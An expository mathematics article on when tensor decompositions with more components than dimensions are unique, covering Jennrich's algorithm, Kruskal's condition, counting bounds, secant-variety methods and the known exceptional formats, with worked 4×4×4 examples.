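# Unique tensor decompositions with more components than dimensions

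## What it means for a tensor decomposition to be unique

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a tensor of order three has entries T_ijk. Tensor decomposition means writing such an array as a sum of simple arrays, each built from one vector per index. Researchers in statistics, signal processing and machine learning can use it to recover hidden causes from data because the decomposition is often unique, meaning that only one set of simple arrays adds up to the tensor. Matrix decompositions of this kind are almost never unique, but tensor decompositions can be, even when the sum has more terms than the array has rows, which is called the overcomplete case.

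*Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (Janzamin, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple application. Suppose each document in a collection has one hidden topic, and each topic h is a list μ_h of word probabilities. The probabilities that a document's first three words are i, j and k form a third-order tensor. This tensor is the sum over topics of w_h μ_h⊗μ_h⊗μ_h, where w_h is the frequency of topic h and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. If this decomposition is unique, counts of word triples determine the topics. Counts of word pairs form only a matrix, which does not determine the topics.

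### Components, rank and slices

Let each index of a third-order tensor T run from 1 to n, the side length. Three vectors a, b and c of length n give the rank-one term a⊗b⊗c, which is the tensor with entries a_i b_j c_k. A CP decomposition (for "canonical polyadic") writes T as a sum of r such terms:

T = a_1⊗b_1⊗c_1 + a_2⊗b_2⊗c_2 + … + a_r⊗b_r⊗c_r

Each term is a component, and the vectors in it are its factors. The rank of T is the smallest r for which such a sum exists. For a matrix, the rank-one term a⊗b is abᵀ, and this rank is the ordinary matrix rank.

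Tensor rank behaves less well than matrix rank. An n×n matrix has rank at most n, while the rank of an n×n×n tensor can exceed n and has only n² as a simple ceiling, because the tensor consists of n matrices of rank at most n each. Almost every matrix has the largest rank its size permits. This fails for tensors already at size 2×2×2, where Bernardi, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker Guide to: Secant Varieties and Tensor Decomposition*, give 2 as the rank of almost all complex tensors and 3 as the maximum. A tensor of rank 3 can also be the limit of tensors of rank 2. With e_1 = (1, 0) and e_2 = (0, 1), the tensor

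e_1⊗e_1⊗e_2 + e_1⊗e_2⊗e_1 + e_2⊗e_1⊗e_1

has rank 3, yet the difference of two rank-one terms, (e_1 + εe_2)⊗(e_1 + εe_2)⊗(e_1 + εe_2) − e_1⊗e_1⊗e_1, divided by ε, comes as close to it as one likes when ε shrinks. Nor can one peel off components greedily: Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues (2013), in *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions*, note that subtracting the best rank-one approximation from a tensor can raise its rank.

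Most methods therefore turn the tensor into matrices. Fixing the third index at k gives a matrix T_k, the k-th slice. Put the vectors a_1, …, a_r side by side as the columns of a matrix A, and the vectors b_1, …, b_r as the columns of B. Every slice then has the form

T_k = A D_k Bᵀ,

where D_k is the diagonal matrix that holds the k-th entries of c_1, …, c_r. All slices share A and B and differ only in the diagonal weights.

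A flattening is a map from tensors to matrices, chosen so that the rank of the matrix gives information about the rank of the tensor. The simplest flattening places the slices of an n×n×n tensor side by side in an n×n² matrix. It maps each rank-one term to a rank-one matrix, so a sum of r terms maps to a matrix of rank at most r. The rank of the matrix is therefore a lower bound on the rank of the tensor, but this bound can't exceed n because the matrix has only n rows.

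You can always reorder the terms of a decomposition or move scale between the factors of a term without changing the tensor, since a⊗b⊗c = (2a)⊗(b/2)⊗c. Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, therefore call a decomposition of T into r terms unique if every other decomposition of T into r terms consists of the same rank-one tensors in some order. This implies that r is the rank of T. If T had a decomposition with fewer terms, one could repeatedly split a term t into λt and (1 − λ)t until there were r terms, and varying λ would give different decompositions.

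### Why matrix factorisations rotate

The 2×2 identity matrix equals e_1e_1ᵀ + e_2e_2ᵀ. Rotating both vectors by an angle θ gives f_1 = (cos θ, sin θ) and f_2 = (−sin θ, cos θ). The sum f_1f_1ᵀ + f_2f_2ᵀ has diagonal entries cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 and off-diagonal entries cos θ sin θ − sin θ cos θ = 0, so it is also the identity matrix. Each angle between 0 and 90 degrees gives a different pair of rank-one terms with the same sum.

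Every matrix of rank two or more can be factorised in many ways. If M = UVᵀ and R is a rotation, then M = (UR)(VR)ᵀ, because RRᵀ is the identity. Statisticians call this the rotation problem, and Bhaskara and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence. Janzamin and colleagues illustrate it with a table of test scores, in which each score is the student's verbal strength times the test's verbal demand, plus the same product for quantitative skill. The table has rank two, so we can infer that two abilities are at work, but we can't tell which student is strongest in either, because different factorisations give the students different strengths.

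If every test has a written and an oral part, and the two abilities count differently in each, the scores form a tensor with two slices and the freedom to rotate disappears. For example, the tensor e_1⊗e_1⊗e_1 + e_2⊗e_2⊗e_2 has a first slice with 1 in the upper left corner and 0 elsewhere, and a second slice with 1 in the lower right corner and 0 elsewhere. The two slices add up to the identity. If the rotated vectors f_1 and f_2 could replace e_1 and e_2, the first slice would equal p f_1f_1ᵀ + q f_2f_2ᵀ for some weights p and q. Its off-diagonal entry, (p − q) cos θ sin θ, must be zero, so either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees or p = q. In the first case, the rotation only swaps the vectors or changes their signs. The second case is impossible because the first slice would be a multiple of the identity, which it is not.

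### Jennrich's algorithm

The same idea gives an algorithm for any tensor that meets three conditions:

- the vectors a_1, …, a_r are linearly independent;
- the vectors b_1, …, b_r are linearly independent;
- no two of the vectors c_1, …, c_r are multiples of each other.

Under these conditions T has rank r, its decomposition is unique, and a computation with eigenvectors finds it. The method is usually called Jennrich's algorithm, or simultaneous diagonalisation. Koiran (2024), in *An Efficient Uniqueness Theorem for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition*, considers the first name historically doubtful because Richard Harshman's early paper credits Jennrich with the uniqueness theorem and a different algorithm.

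Take r = n, so that A and B are square and invertible. The steps are these.

1. Draw two random vectors of weights, x and y, and form the slice combinations M_x = x_1T_1 + … + x_nT_n and M_y = y_1T_1 + … + y_nT_n. By the slice formula, M_x = A D_x Bᵀ, where D_x is diagonal with the inner products ⟨x, c_s⟩ as its entries, and M_y = A D_y Bᵀ likewise.
2. Compute M_x M_y⁻¹. The factor Bᵀ cancels against its inverse, which leaves A D_x D_y⁻¹ A⁻¹. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of A, and the eigenvalue that belongs to a_s is λ_s = ⟨x, c_s⟩ / ⟨y, c_s⟩.
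3. Check that the eigenvalues are distinct. Two of them, λ_s and λ_t, coincide only if ⟨x, c_s⟩⟨y, c_t⟩ = ⟨x, c_t⟩⟨y, c_s⟩. When c_s and c_t are not parallel, random weights satisfy this equation with probability zero. Distinct eigenvalues leave each eigenvector free only in its scale, so the algorithm obtains a_1, …, a_n themselves and not some mixture of them.
4. Repeat the computation with the transposed matrices. M_xᵀ(M_yᵀ)⁻¹ equals B D_x D_y⁻¹ B⁻¹, whose eigenvectors are the columns of B. The eigenvalues are the same as before, so equal eigenvalues show which b belongs to which a.
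5. Solve for the remaining factors. With every a_s and b_s known, the equation T = a_1⊗b_1⊗c_1 + … + a_n⊗b_n⊗c_n is linear in the unknown c_s, and it has exactly one solution because the matrices a_sb_sᵀ are linearly independent.

For an example with n = 2, let T = e_1⊗e_1⊗e_1 + u⊗u⊗u with u = (1, 1). The first slice T_1 has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the second slice T_2 has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). We can use these slices directly as M_y and M_x. The product T_2T_1⁻¹ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 1), and its eigenvectors are (1, 0) with eigenvalue 0 and (1, 1) with eigenvalue 1. These eigenvectors are the factors e_1 and u, which we recover even though they are not orthogonal.

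The algorithm also gives a proof that the decomposition is unique. M_x and M_y depend only on the tensor, so they are the same for every decomposition. Since M_y is invertible, any other decomposition into n terms must also have invertible factor matrices, and their columns must be eigenvectors of the same products, with the same distinct eigenvalues. When r is smaller than n, the same argument works with a pseudo-inverse in place of the inverse.

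The algorithm returns components close to the true ones if the errors in the tensor are small enough. Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Efficient Tensor Decomposition*, states that the error allowed in each entry, relative to the size of the tensor, shrinks only polynomially as n or the condition number of A and B grows and as the directions of the vectors c_s get closer together. The condition number is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest.

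The condition on the third factors is necessary for uniqueness in a decomposition of any size. If c_2 were a multiple of c_1, say c_2 = γc_1, the first two terms would combine into the matrix a_1b_1ᵀ + γa_2b_2ᵀ times c_1, and that matrix has the rotation problem. Linear independence of the a_s and of the b_s is necessary for the algorithm but not for uniqueness. It limits the algorithm to r ≤ n, since a space of n dimensions holds at most n independent vectors.

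When r exceeds n, the cancellation in step 2 fails. A and B now have n rows and r columns, so neither has an inverse. M_y may still be invertible, but its inverse is no longer the product of its factors' inverses. The nearest substitute for the inverse of Bᵀ is its pseudo-inverse, and Bᵀ times its pseudo-inverse is an r×r projection of rank n, not the r×r identity that the cancellation requires. When M_y is invertible, M_x M_y⁻¹ still has eigenvectors, but there are only n of them for r unknown vectors, and in general they are not factors of the tensor.

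### Five components in four dimensions

A small tensor makes this concrete. Take the 4×4×4 array with 2 on the main diagonal, where i = j = k, and 1 everywhere else. Write e_i for the vector with 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere, and 1 for the vector (1, 1, 1, 1). The term 1⊗1⊗1 puts a 1 in all 64 places, and each term e_i⊗e_i⊗e_i adds another 1 at one diagonal place, so

T = e_1⊗e_1⊗e_1 + e_2⊗e_2⊗e_2 + e_3⊗e_3⊗e_3 + e_4⊗e_4⊗e_4 + 1⊗1⊗1.

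This sum has five components in four dimensions, and it is the only way to write T as a sum of five rank-one terms. This follows from a condition that Kruskal published in 1977, which a later section applies to T. The corresponding sum of five matrix terms is not unique. It equals the 4×4 matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, which has rank 4, so five terms are one more than necessary and infinitely many other sums of five rank-one matrices give the same matrix.

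Jennrich's algorithm does not find the five components. A combination of slices with weights x is the diagonal matrix of x_1, …, x_4 with the constant x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 added to every entry. If e_1 were an eigenvector of M_x M_y⁻¹, the ratios x_2/y_2, x_3/y_3 and x_4/y_4 would all have to equal (x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)/(y_1 + y_2 + y_3 + y_4). For the vector 1 to be an eigenvector, all four ratios x_i/y_i would have to be equal. Random weights satisfy neither condition, so the four computed eigenvectors include none of the five factors, and they change with each new draw of weights. The last step then has no solution, because no four rank-one terms add up to T. The plain flattening does not help either, because it is a 4×16 matrix of rank 4, one less than the number of components.

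### Uniqueness, computation and certification

We can therefore know that this array's decomposition is unique and still lack a method for finding it. Three questions need separate answers for any tensor. Is its decomposition unique? Can an algorithm find the components efficiently, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of n? Can we certify uniqueness by checking that this particular tensor has no other decomposition?

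When r is at most n, Jennrich's algorithm answers all of these questions. It finds the components, and we can then check the three conditions by computing two matrix ranks and comparing the vectors c_s in pairs. For larger r, Kothari and colleagues report that the decomposition stays unique for almost all choices of components up to some constant fraction of n², while the known efficient algorithms for such tensors work only up to a small multiple of n. For n = 512, the rank is at most 512² = 262,144, and Jennrich's algorithm works up to rank 512.

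A certificate of uniqueness must include a proof that no shorter sum exists. Exhibiting r components proves only that the rank is at most r, whereas uniqueness implies that it is exactly r. Koiran uses this connection to turn a known technique for proving lower bounds on tensor rank into a decomposition algorithm. Rank detection is the more modest task of finding the number r without finding the components. Kothari and colleagues use it to study the limits of flattenings, since there is little hope of extracting the components with a method that cannot even count them from the rank of a matrix.

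No efficient algorithm is likely to handle every tensor. Johan Håstad proved in 1990 that computing the rank of a tensor with rational entries is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all inputs would yield one for every problem in the class NP. *Most tensor problems are NP-hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2009) extended the hardness to real and complex numbers and to many related problems. *How hard is the tensor rank?* (Shitov, 2016) showed that computing the rank is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in the same number system. Over the integers, no algorithm can decide this in general, however long it runs. Whether one exists for the rational numbers is an open question, according to *Reconstruction Algorithms for Low-Rank Tensors and Depth-3 Multilinear Circuits* (2021). These results concern the worst case, so efficient methods may still exist for most tensors,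 or for all that meet a stated condition. Koiran points out that even the worst case is unsettled for tensors with only three or four slices.

### Generic, perturbed and random components

Theorems about efficient decomposition therefore rely on an assumption about the components, and the number of components that can be recovered depends heavily on that assumption.

The weakest common assumption is that the components are generic. A statement holds for generic components if there is a polynomial in the entries of the factors, not identically zero, and the statement is true wherever that polynomial is nonzero. All exceptions then lie in the polynomial's zero set, which has volume zero. For example, n generic vectors in n dimensions are linearly independent, with the determinant as the polynomial. A generic theorem covers almost all tensors of a given rank, but it does not by itself establish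 the result for any particular tensor. The 4×4×4 array above has factors full of zeros and ones, and only a direct check can show that it is not an exception.

Generic results also tend to assume exact arithmetic. Two unit vectors at an angle of a millionth of a radian are linearly independent, but the matrix containing them has a condition number of about two million, so a tiny error in the data can ruin the result. Any tensor estimated from a finite sample contains such errors. Bhaskara and colleagues say that overcomplete algorithms that need the exact tensor would have no applications in learning.

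Their remedy is the smoothed model. An adversary chooses the factors, and independent Gaussian noise with variance ρ²/n per coordinate is then added to each one. The algorithm receives the tensor built from the perturbed factors, possibly with some further error in its entries, and must recover the perturbed components with high probability in time polynomial in n and 1/ρ. Vijayaraghavan explains that perturbing each of the tensor's n³ entries instead would probably not make the problem easier, since an algorithm for that model would likely give good approximations in the worst case too. Bhaskara and colleagues also require an exponentially small probability of failure, because the components are perturbed only once and a failed attempt can't be repeated with new noise.

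*The smoothed complexity of Frank-Wolfe methods via conditioning of random matrices* (2020) includes a calculation that shows how large the gap between generic uniqueness and tolerance of noise can be. Kruskal's theorem gives uniqueness for generic factors up to r = 3n/2 − 1. A robust version of Kruskal's theorem adds an error bound, but at r = 3n/2 − 1 that bound is polynomial for at most an exponentially small fraction of Gaussian factor matrices, even though Kruskal's condition holds for them with probability one. The calculation concerns only this theorem, and a different analysis might do better, but it shows that a uniqueness result for almost all tensors need not come with a useful error bound.

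The strongest assumption is that the components are random, with factors drawn independently from a fixed distribution such as the Gaussian. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Two random unit vectors with n = 512 typically have an inner product of around 1/√512, or 0.04, whereas the normalised vectors e_i and 1 in the 4×4×4 array have an inner product of 0.5. Algorithms for random components use this near-orthogonality to handle far more components than algorithms for generic components can. Kothari and colleagues observe that this strategy fails even in the smoothed model, where the noise can be much smaller than the vectors the adversary chose. An exact algorithm for generic components, by contrast, works on random ones with probability one.

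The question of uniqueness arises for neural networks because some layers compute polynomials of their inputs, and the coefficients of a polynomial form a tensor. The products that such a layer computes internally correspond to rank-one terms. The layer may compute more products, or represent more features of the data, than it has input dimensions. Whether the layer's function determines those products or features is then a question about the uniqueness of an overcomplete decomposition. The components come from training, so they need not be generic or random.

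## How many components can be unique: the counting bound and its exceptions

Jennrich's algorithm works for at most n components, but decompositions with far more can still be unique. Comparing the number of unknowns in a decomposition with the number of entries in the tensor gives an upper limit on how many components a unique decomposition can have.

### The counting bound

The factors of a rank-one term a⊗b⊗c contain 3n numbers. Two of these are redundant, because scale can move between the factors. Each term therefore has 3n − 2 free parameters, and r terms have r(3n − 2). The tensor supplies n³ equations, one per entry. If r(3n − 2) is larger than n³, there are more unknowns than equations, and a generic sum of r terms has infinitely many decompositions. Uniqueness for generic components thus requires

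r ≤ n³/(3n − 2),

which is slightly more than n²/3. For an array with side lengths a, b and c, Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011), in *On Generic Identifiability of 3-Tensors of Small Rank*, give the corresponding limit as abc/(a + b + c − 2), rounded down.

For n = 4 the limit is 64/10, so at most 6 components can be unique. For n = 512 it is 134,217,728/1,534, or 87,495 components, about 171 times as many as Jennrich's algorithm can find.

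The rank of a typical tensor is nearly equal to the counting bound. Strassen and Lickteig proved that, for every n except 3, almost every complex n×n×n tensor has rank n³/(3n − 2), rounded up. This is 7 for n = 4 and 87,496 for n = 512. For n ≥ 3, a generic decomposition can therefore be unique only if its rank is lower than that of almost all tensors of the same size.

Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee that a generic sum has a unique decomposition. Some parameters may be redundant, which allows infinitely many decompositions. For example, a sum of two 4×4 rank-one matrices has 2 × 7 = 14 free parameters, fewer than the 16 entries, but the 4×4 matrices of rank two form a set of only 12 dimensions. The other two parameters mix the two terms without changing their sum, as in the rotation problem. Even when no parameter is redundant, a system of polynomial equations can have several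 solutions, as x² = 4 does, so a generic sum may still have more than one decomposition.

### Secant varieties and tangent spaces

Geometers test whether parameters are redundant by computing the dimension of a secant variety. The r-th secant variety is the set of all sums of r rank-one tensors, together with the limits of such sums. Its expected dimension is r(3n − 2), or n³ if that is smaller. Bernardi and colleagues call the set of rank-one tensors defective if the actual dimension is lower than expected for some r. For such an r, a generic tensor of rank r has infinitely many decompositions. If the dimension is r(3n − 2), a generic tensor of rank r has finitely many.

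A dimension is easiest to compute from a tangent space, which contains the directions in which a point can move while staying in the set. Changing the factors of a⊗b⊗c by small multiples of x, y and z changes the term, to first order, by a multiple of

x⊗b⊗c + a⊗y⊗c + a⊗b⊗z.

These tensors, for all x, y and z, make up the tangent space at a⊗b⊗c. It has 3n − 2 dimensions rather than 3n because a⊗b⊗c itself occurs in all three parts.

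Terracini's lemma extends this to sums. For generic components, the tangent space of the secant variety at T = a_1⊗b_1⊗c_1 + … + a_r⊗b_r⊗c_r is the span of the r tangent spaces at the components, because T can move within the set of such sums only if its components move. Finding the dimension of the secant variety therefore reduces to computing the rank of one matrix, whose columns span the r tangent spaces.

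The 4×4×4 array with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere is the sum of five components, the four tensors e_i⊗e_i⊗e_i and 1⊗1⊗1, where 1 is the all-ones vector. The tangent space at e_i⊗e_i⊗e_i contains exactly the tensors that are zero except at the 10 places where at least two of the three indices equal i. These four sets of places don't overlap, so the four tangent spaces together have 40 dimensions and cover every place with a repeated index. The remaining 24 places have three different indices. The tangent space at 1⊗1⊗1 has 10 dimensions and consists of the tensors with entries x_i + y_j + z_k. If such a tensor is zero at all 24 places, then for any two different indices i and j, the entry is zero for both remaining values of k, so z_k is the same for both. Every pair of values of k arises this way, so all the z_k are equal. The same argument shows that all the x_i are equal and all the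 y_j are equal, so every entry of the tensor is the same and must be zero. The fifth tangent space therefore adds its full 10 dimensions, for a total of 50 = 5 × 10. Because a determinant that is nonzero at one point is nonzero almost everywhere, the total is also 50 for almost every choice of five components. Almost all 4×4×4 tensors of rank five therefore have only finitely many decompositions.

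### From finitely many decompositions to one

Chiantini and Ottaviani use the same tangent spaces to prove that a decomposition is unique. Let T be the sum of r generic components, and let H be the span of the tangent spaces at those components. The decomposition is unique if these components and their multiples are the only rank-one tensors whose tangent spaces lie in H. Suppose T had a second decomposition with a new component q. By Terracini's lemma, the tangent space at T is both H and the span of the tangent spaces at the components of the second decomposition. H would then contain the tangent space at q, which contradicts the assumption.

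A format is called tangentially weakly defective if H contains a further tangent space. Chiantini and Ciliberto's older notion of weak defectivity instead uses a generic hyperplane through H, where a hyperplane is a space with one dimension less than the whole. A format is weakly defective if such a hyperplane contains the tangent space at another rank-one tensor. Since a hyperplane is larger than H, this can happen even when H contains no further tangent space.

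In the 4×4×4 example, H consists of all tensors whose entries at the 24 places with three different indices have the form x_i + y_j + z_k. If H contains the tangent space at a⊗b⊗c, it contains e_m⊗b⊗c for every m. This tensor has entries b_j c_k in the mth slice and zeros elsewhere, so it is in H only if b_j c_k has the same value for all distinct j and k other than m. If that value is nonzero for some m, b and c are multiples of the all-ones vector 1. If it is zero for every m, b and c are multiples of the same e_i. The same argument applies to a, so the five components are the only points of tangency.

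This proves that almost every 4×4×4 tensor of rank five has exactly one decomposition. For the example array itself, Kruskal's condition is still needed.

### The computer test

Searching larger arrays for further tangency points requires solving polynomial equations. Chiantini and Ottaviani did this with a computer algebra system for n×n×n tensors up to n = 7, but at n = 8 their program needed too much time and memory. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2014), in *An Algorithm for Generic and Low-Rank Specific Identifiability of Complex Tensors*, replaced the search with a second rank computation. The test for an n×n×n tensor has these steps:

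1. Draw r random components whose entries are integers modulo a prime, usually 127.
2. Write down 3n − 2 vectors that span the tangent space at each component, and use all of them as columns of one matrix. It has n³ rows and r(3n − 2) columns, for example 64 rows and 50 columns for n = 4 and r = 5.
3. Compute the rank by Gaussian elimination. If the columns are independent, a generic tensor of rank r has finitely many decompositions. If not, stop, because either the format is defective or the draw was unlucky.
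4. Find the linear equations that all columns satisfy. There are n³ − r(3n − 2) independent ones, which is 14 in the example. They define H.
5. Insert a variable rank-one tensor into each equation, with one entry of each factor fixed at 1 to remove the scaling. This gives a polynomial in 3n − 3 variables. Compute its matrix of second derivatives at the first component, and put these matrices side by side.
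6. If the combined matrix has rank 3n − 3, which is 9 in the example, decompositions with r generic components are unique.

A tangency point is a rank-one tensor at which all the polynomials in step 5 and their first derivatives are zero. Full rank in step 6 means that no small movement away from the first component keeps the derivatives at zero, so there are no other tangency points nearby. The test doesn't need to check for tangency points further away. If T had a second decomposition, slightly changing the weights of that decomposition's terms would move T but, by Terracini's lemma, leave the tangent space H unchanged. The components of the first decomposition would then have to move too, tracing curves of tangency points through their original positions. Step 6 shows that no such curves exist.

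Working modulo 127 keeps the numbers small and avoids rounding errors. A determinant that is nonzero modulo 127 is also nonzero as an ordinary integer, so a positive result is a proof for complex tensors. A negative result is inconclusive. Chiantini and colleagues found formats, the smallest of them 8×3×3×2, that are tangentially weakly defective at the largest rank they tested but still have unique decompositions at that rank.

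If decompositions with generic components are unique at one rank, they are also unique at every lower rank, so only the largest rank needs testing. Chiantini and colleagues used this to check every format with at most 15,000 entries, whereas an earlier computation had stopped at 100. Apart from the exceptions they list, uniqueness held for all 75,993 formats at every rank below n³/(3n − 2) for n × n × n tensors, or below the equivalent bound for other shapes. For cubes, this covers side lengths up to 24 and, at that size, up to 197 components.

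Their test does not cover a rank equal to the counting limit, which is possible only when the limit is a whole number. This gap does not matter for n×n×n tensors with n > 1, because their limit, n³/(3n − 2), is a whole number only when n = 2. If 3n − 2 divides n³, it also divides (3n)³, which leaves remainder 8 on division by 3n − 2, so 3n − 2 must divide 8. When n = 2, the limit is two components, and uniqueness follows from Jennrich's algorithm. For other shapes, uniqueness can fail at the limit. A generic 3×3×5 tensor has rank 5, which equals its limit, and Chiantini and Ottaviani cite a proof by ten Berge that it has six decompositions.

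### The exceptional formats

The table lists the known cases for third-order tensors and two cases of higher order. The 3×3×3 and 3×3×6 formats are each one example from an infinite family.

| Format | Components | Parameters | Entries | Decompositions of a generic tensor of this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3×3 | 4 | 28 | 27 | infinitely many |
| 3×4×4 | 5 | 45 | 48 | infinitely many |
| 4×4×4 | 6 | 60 | 64 | exactly two |
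| 3×6×6 | 8 | 104 | 108 | finitely many, at least six |
| 3×3×6 | 5 | 50 | 54 | exactly six |
| 2×2×n×n | 2n − 1 | 4n² − 1 | 4n² | infinitely many |
| 2×2×2×2×2 | 5 | 30 | 32 | more than one |

Sums of four components in the 3×3×3 format form a set of smaller dimension than expected. They have 28 parameters but don't fill the 27-dimensional space of tensors, and almost every 3×3×3 tensor has rank 5 instead of 4. Chiantini and Ottaviani list the same defect for all 3×b×b formats with b odd and (3b − 1)/2 components. The smallest is 3×3×3, and the next is 3×5×5 with seven components. The counting bound already rules out uniqueness at these ranks. A generic 3×3×3 tensor of rank 3 has a unique decomposition, as Jennrich's algorithm shows. *One Example of General Unidentifiable Tensors* (Chiantini, Mella and Ottaviani, 2013) lists rank 3 as the non-unique case for this format, which must be a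 slip.

The 4×4×4 format with six components is an exception to uniqueness below the limit. Chiantini and Ottaviani prove that six generic rank-one tensors lie on a curve of rank-one tensors that spans a 12-dimensional space. The curve is elliptic, meaning smooth and of genus one. Six points on it and six weights make 12 parameters, just enough to reach a generic tensor in that space. An older theorem on elliptic curves shows that exactly two sets of six points on the curve give such a tensor. One set is the original six components, and the other consists of six different points.

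Suppose a DNA sample contains several types of short strings, each three positions long, and within a type the bases at the three positions are independent. The frequencies of the base triples form a 4×4×4 tensor with one component per type. With up to five types, the frequencies determine the types. With six, two sets of components fit the data equally well, at least over the complex numbers. With seven or more, infinitely many sets fit.

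For the 3×6×6 format with eight components, Chiantini, Mella and Ottaviani replace the curve with a four-dimensional family of rank-one tensors that contains all eight components and spans 40 dimensions. A computer calculation shows that a generic tensor in this span is a sum of eight members of the family in at least six ways. They could not prove there are exactly six, because their method gives only a lower bound and more than one such family might contain the same eight components.

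In long arrays, uniqueness fails for a simpler reason. The slices of a generic 3×3×6 tensor of rank 5, taken along the long side, span a five-dimensional space of 3×3 matrices. This space contains exactly six rank-one matrices up to scale, and any five of them give a decomposition. With four components, the slices span a four-dimensional space whose only rank-one matrices, up to scale, are the four in the decomposition, so the decomposition is unique. More generally, Chiantini and Ottaviani prove that if the longest side c of an a×b×c array is at least (a − 1)(b − 1) + 2, a generic decomposition with r components is unique exactly when r ≤ (a − 1)(b − 1), however large c is.

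### Theorems for every side length

The computer test covers finitely many formats, and an array with n = 512 is far too large for it. Chiantini and Ottaviani proved a bound for all sizes. If 2^α and 2^β are the largest powers of two that do not exceed the two shortest sides, generic decompositions are unique up to r = 2^(α+β−2). For a cube whose side is a power of two, this is n²/4. For other cubes it is at least (n + 1)²/16. The proof splits one index range in half, places some components in each half, and repeats this until only small arrays remain to be checked. Using powers of three sometimes gives a better bound. For n = 27 it is 81 components instead of 64, still well short of the limit of 249.

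Strassen had already come closer to the limit in 1983 for some cases. Bocci, Chiantini and Ottaviani extended his result to every n, showing that decompositions with up to ⌊n³/(3n − 2)⌋ − n generic components are unique. This bound is poor for small arrays but has the right leading term, n²/3.

More recent work reduces uniqueness to the dimension question. Casarotti and Mella (2019), in *From non Defectivity to Identifiability*, started from an observation about the known examples. Whenever generic tensors of rank r had several decompositions, those of rank r + 1 had infinitely many. They proved that this must happen if r is large enough compared with the dimension of the set of rank-one tensors. Massarenti and Mella (2022), in *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties*, removed the requirement that r be large. For cubes, their theorem implies that generic decompositions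 into r terms are unique if

- (r + 1)(3n − 2) ≤ n³, and
- the secant variety for r + 1 components has its expected dimension.

The proof shows that if generic decompositions into r terms are not unique, the tangent space at one more generic component must overlap H, the span of the first r tangent spaces. The r + 1 tangent spaces then span too few dimensions, which contradicts the second condition.

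Lickteig proved in 1985 that no cube other than 3×3×3 is defective. Together, the two theorems show that a decomposition into generic components is unique for up to one less than the counting limit. The next table compares the results for the two example sizes.

| Result for generic components | n = 4 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Jennrich's algorithm | 4 | 512 |
| Kruskal's condition | 5 | 767 |
| Chiantini and Ottaviani | 4 | 65,536 |
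| Bocci, Chiantini and Ottaviani | 2 | 86,983 |
| Massarenti and Mella, with Lickteig's theorem | 5 | 87,494 |
| Counting limit | 6 | 87,495 |

For n = 512 these theorems leave only r = 87,495 undecided. Mathematicians expect uniqueness there too, but it needs its own proof because this is the last rank below the limit, where uniqueness fails for 4×4×4 arrays. The theorem also implies that generic decompositions can fail to be unique only at the last rank below the counting limit, at a defective rank, or at the rank just before a defective one. The 4×4×4, 3×6×6, 2×2×2×2×2 and 3×3×6 exceptions all occur at the last rank below the limit, which is 5.4 for 3×3×6.

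These results apply to generic components, and special tensors can have non-unique decompositions at any rank above one. *An Algorithm for the Non-Identifiability of Rank-3 Tensors* (Santarsiero, 2022) uses a classification with six families of such tensors at rank three. Wherever the generic decomposition is unique, an arbitrarily small generic change to the components of a special tensor makes its decomposition unique.

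### Symmetric and partially symmetric tensors

A symmetric tensor's entries stay the same when its indices change places, as in the 4×4×4 example. Symmetric tensors have volume zero among all tensors, so theorems about generic tensors do not cover them, and they need a separate count. A symmetric term v⊗v⊗v has n parameters, and a symmetric tensor of order three has n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 independent entries. The limit is therefore (n + 1)(n + 2)/6 terms, about half the limit for ordinary tensors, or 43,947 for n = 512.

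Below this limit the question is completely settled. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015), in *On Generic Identifiability of Symmetric Tensors of Subgeneric Rank*, completed the proof that a generic symmetric tensor of order three or more has only one decomposition into symmetric terms at every rank strictly below the limit, with three exceptions:

- order 6, side length 3, nine components;
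- order 4, side length 4, eight components;
- order 3, side length 6, nine components.

In each of these cases there are exactly two decompositions, again because an elliptic curve passes through the components. The last case is missing from several earlier published lists. Vannieuwenhoven found it while running the computer test on symmetric tensors, and Ranestad and Voisin had also found it independently.

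For n = 4 the symmetric limit is exactly 5, so the theorem covers four components. The five-component example is at the limit, where Kruskal's condition still applies.

Tensors can also be partially symmetric, meaning symmetric only within certain groups of indices. Massarenti and Mella found a new exception among these, a tensor of order six with side length 2 that is symmetric within each of three pairs of indices. With six components it has exactly two decompositions. *Non-defectivity of Segre-Veronese varieties* (2024) gives new dimension results for partially symmetric tensors and uses Massarenti and Mella's theorem to derive uniqueness from them. The classification remains open where one of these groups of indices contains only one or two indices. This includes tensors of order three that are symmetric in two indices, as in a bilinear layer. Massarenti and Mella give a bound that holds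 for all partially symmetric formats, but for such a tensor with n = 512 it guarantees uniqueness only up to 127 components.

The dimension method also works for sums of terms other than rank-one tensors. *Identifiability from Moments in Independent Component Analysis Mixture Models* (2026) proves non-defectivity for moment tensors of order five and higher, where each term comes from a whole statistical model, up to an explicit number of terms.

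### From complex to real numbers

The theorems above are about complex tensors, but uniqueness also holds for real ones, such as data and network weights. The exceptional components lie in the zero set of some nonzero polynomial, and such a polynomial cannot vanish at every real point, so almost all real components are generic in the complex sense too. *Sample Complexity of Low-rank Tensor Recovery from Uniformly Random Entries* (2024) also relies on this step. If a tensor built from r such components has no other complex decomposition into r terms, it has no other real one, since every real decomposition is also a complex one.

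A tensor with more than one decomposition over the complex numbers can still have only one over the reals. For example, a 4×4×4 tensor built from six generic real components has a second decomposition, which might contain non-real vectors. If it does, the real decomposition is unique. Because the tensor is real, complex conjugation must map the second decomposition to itself, so any non-real components come in conjugate pairs.

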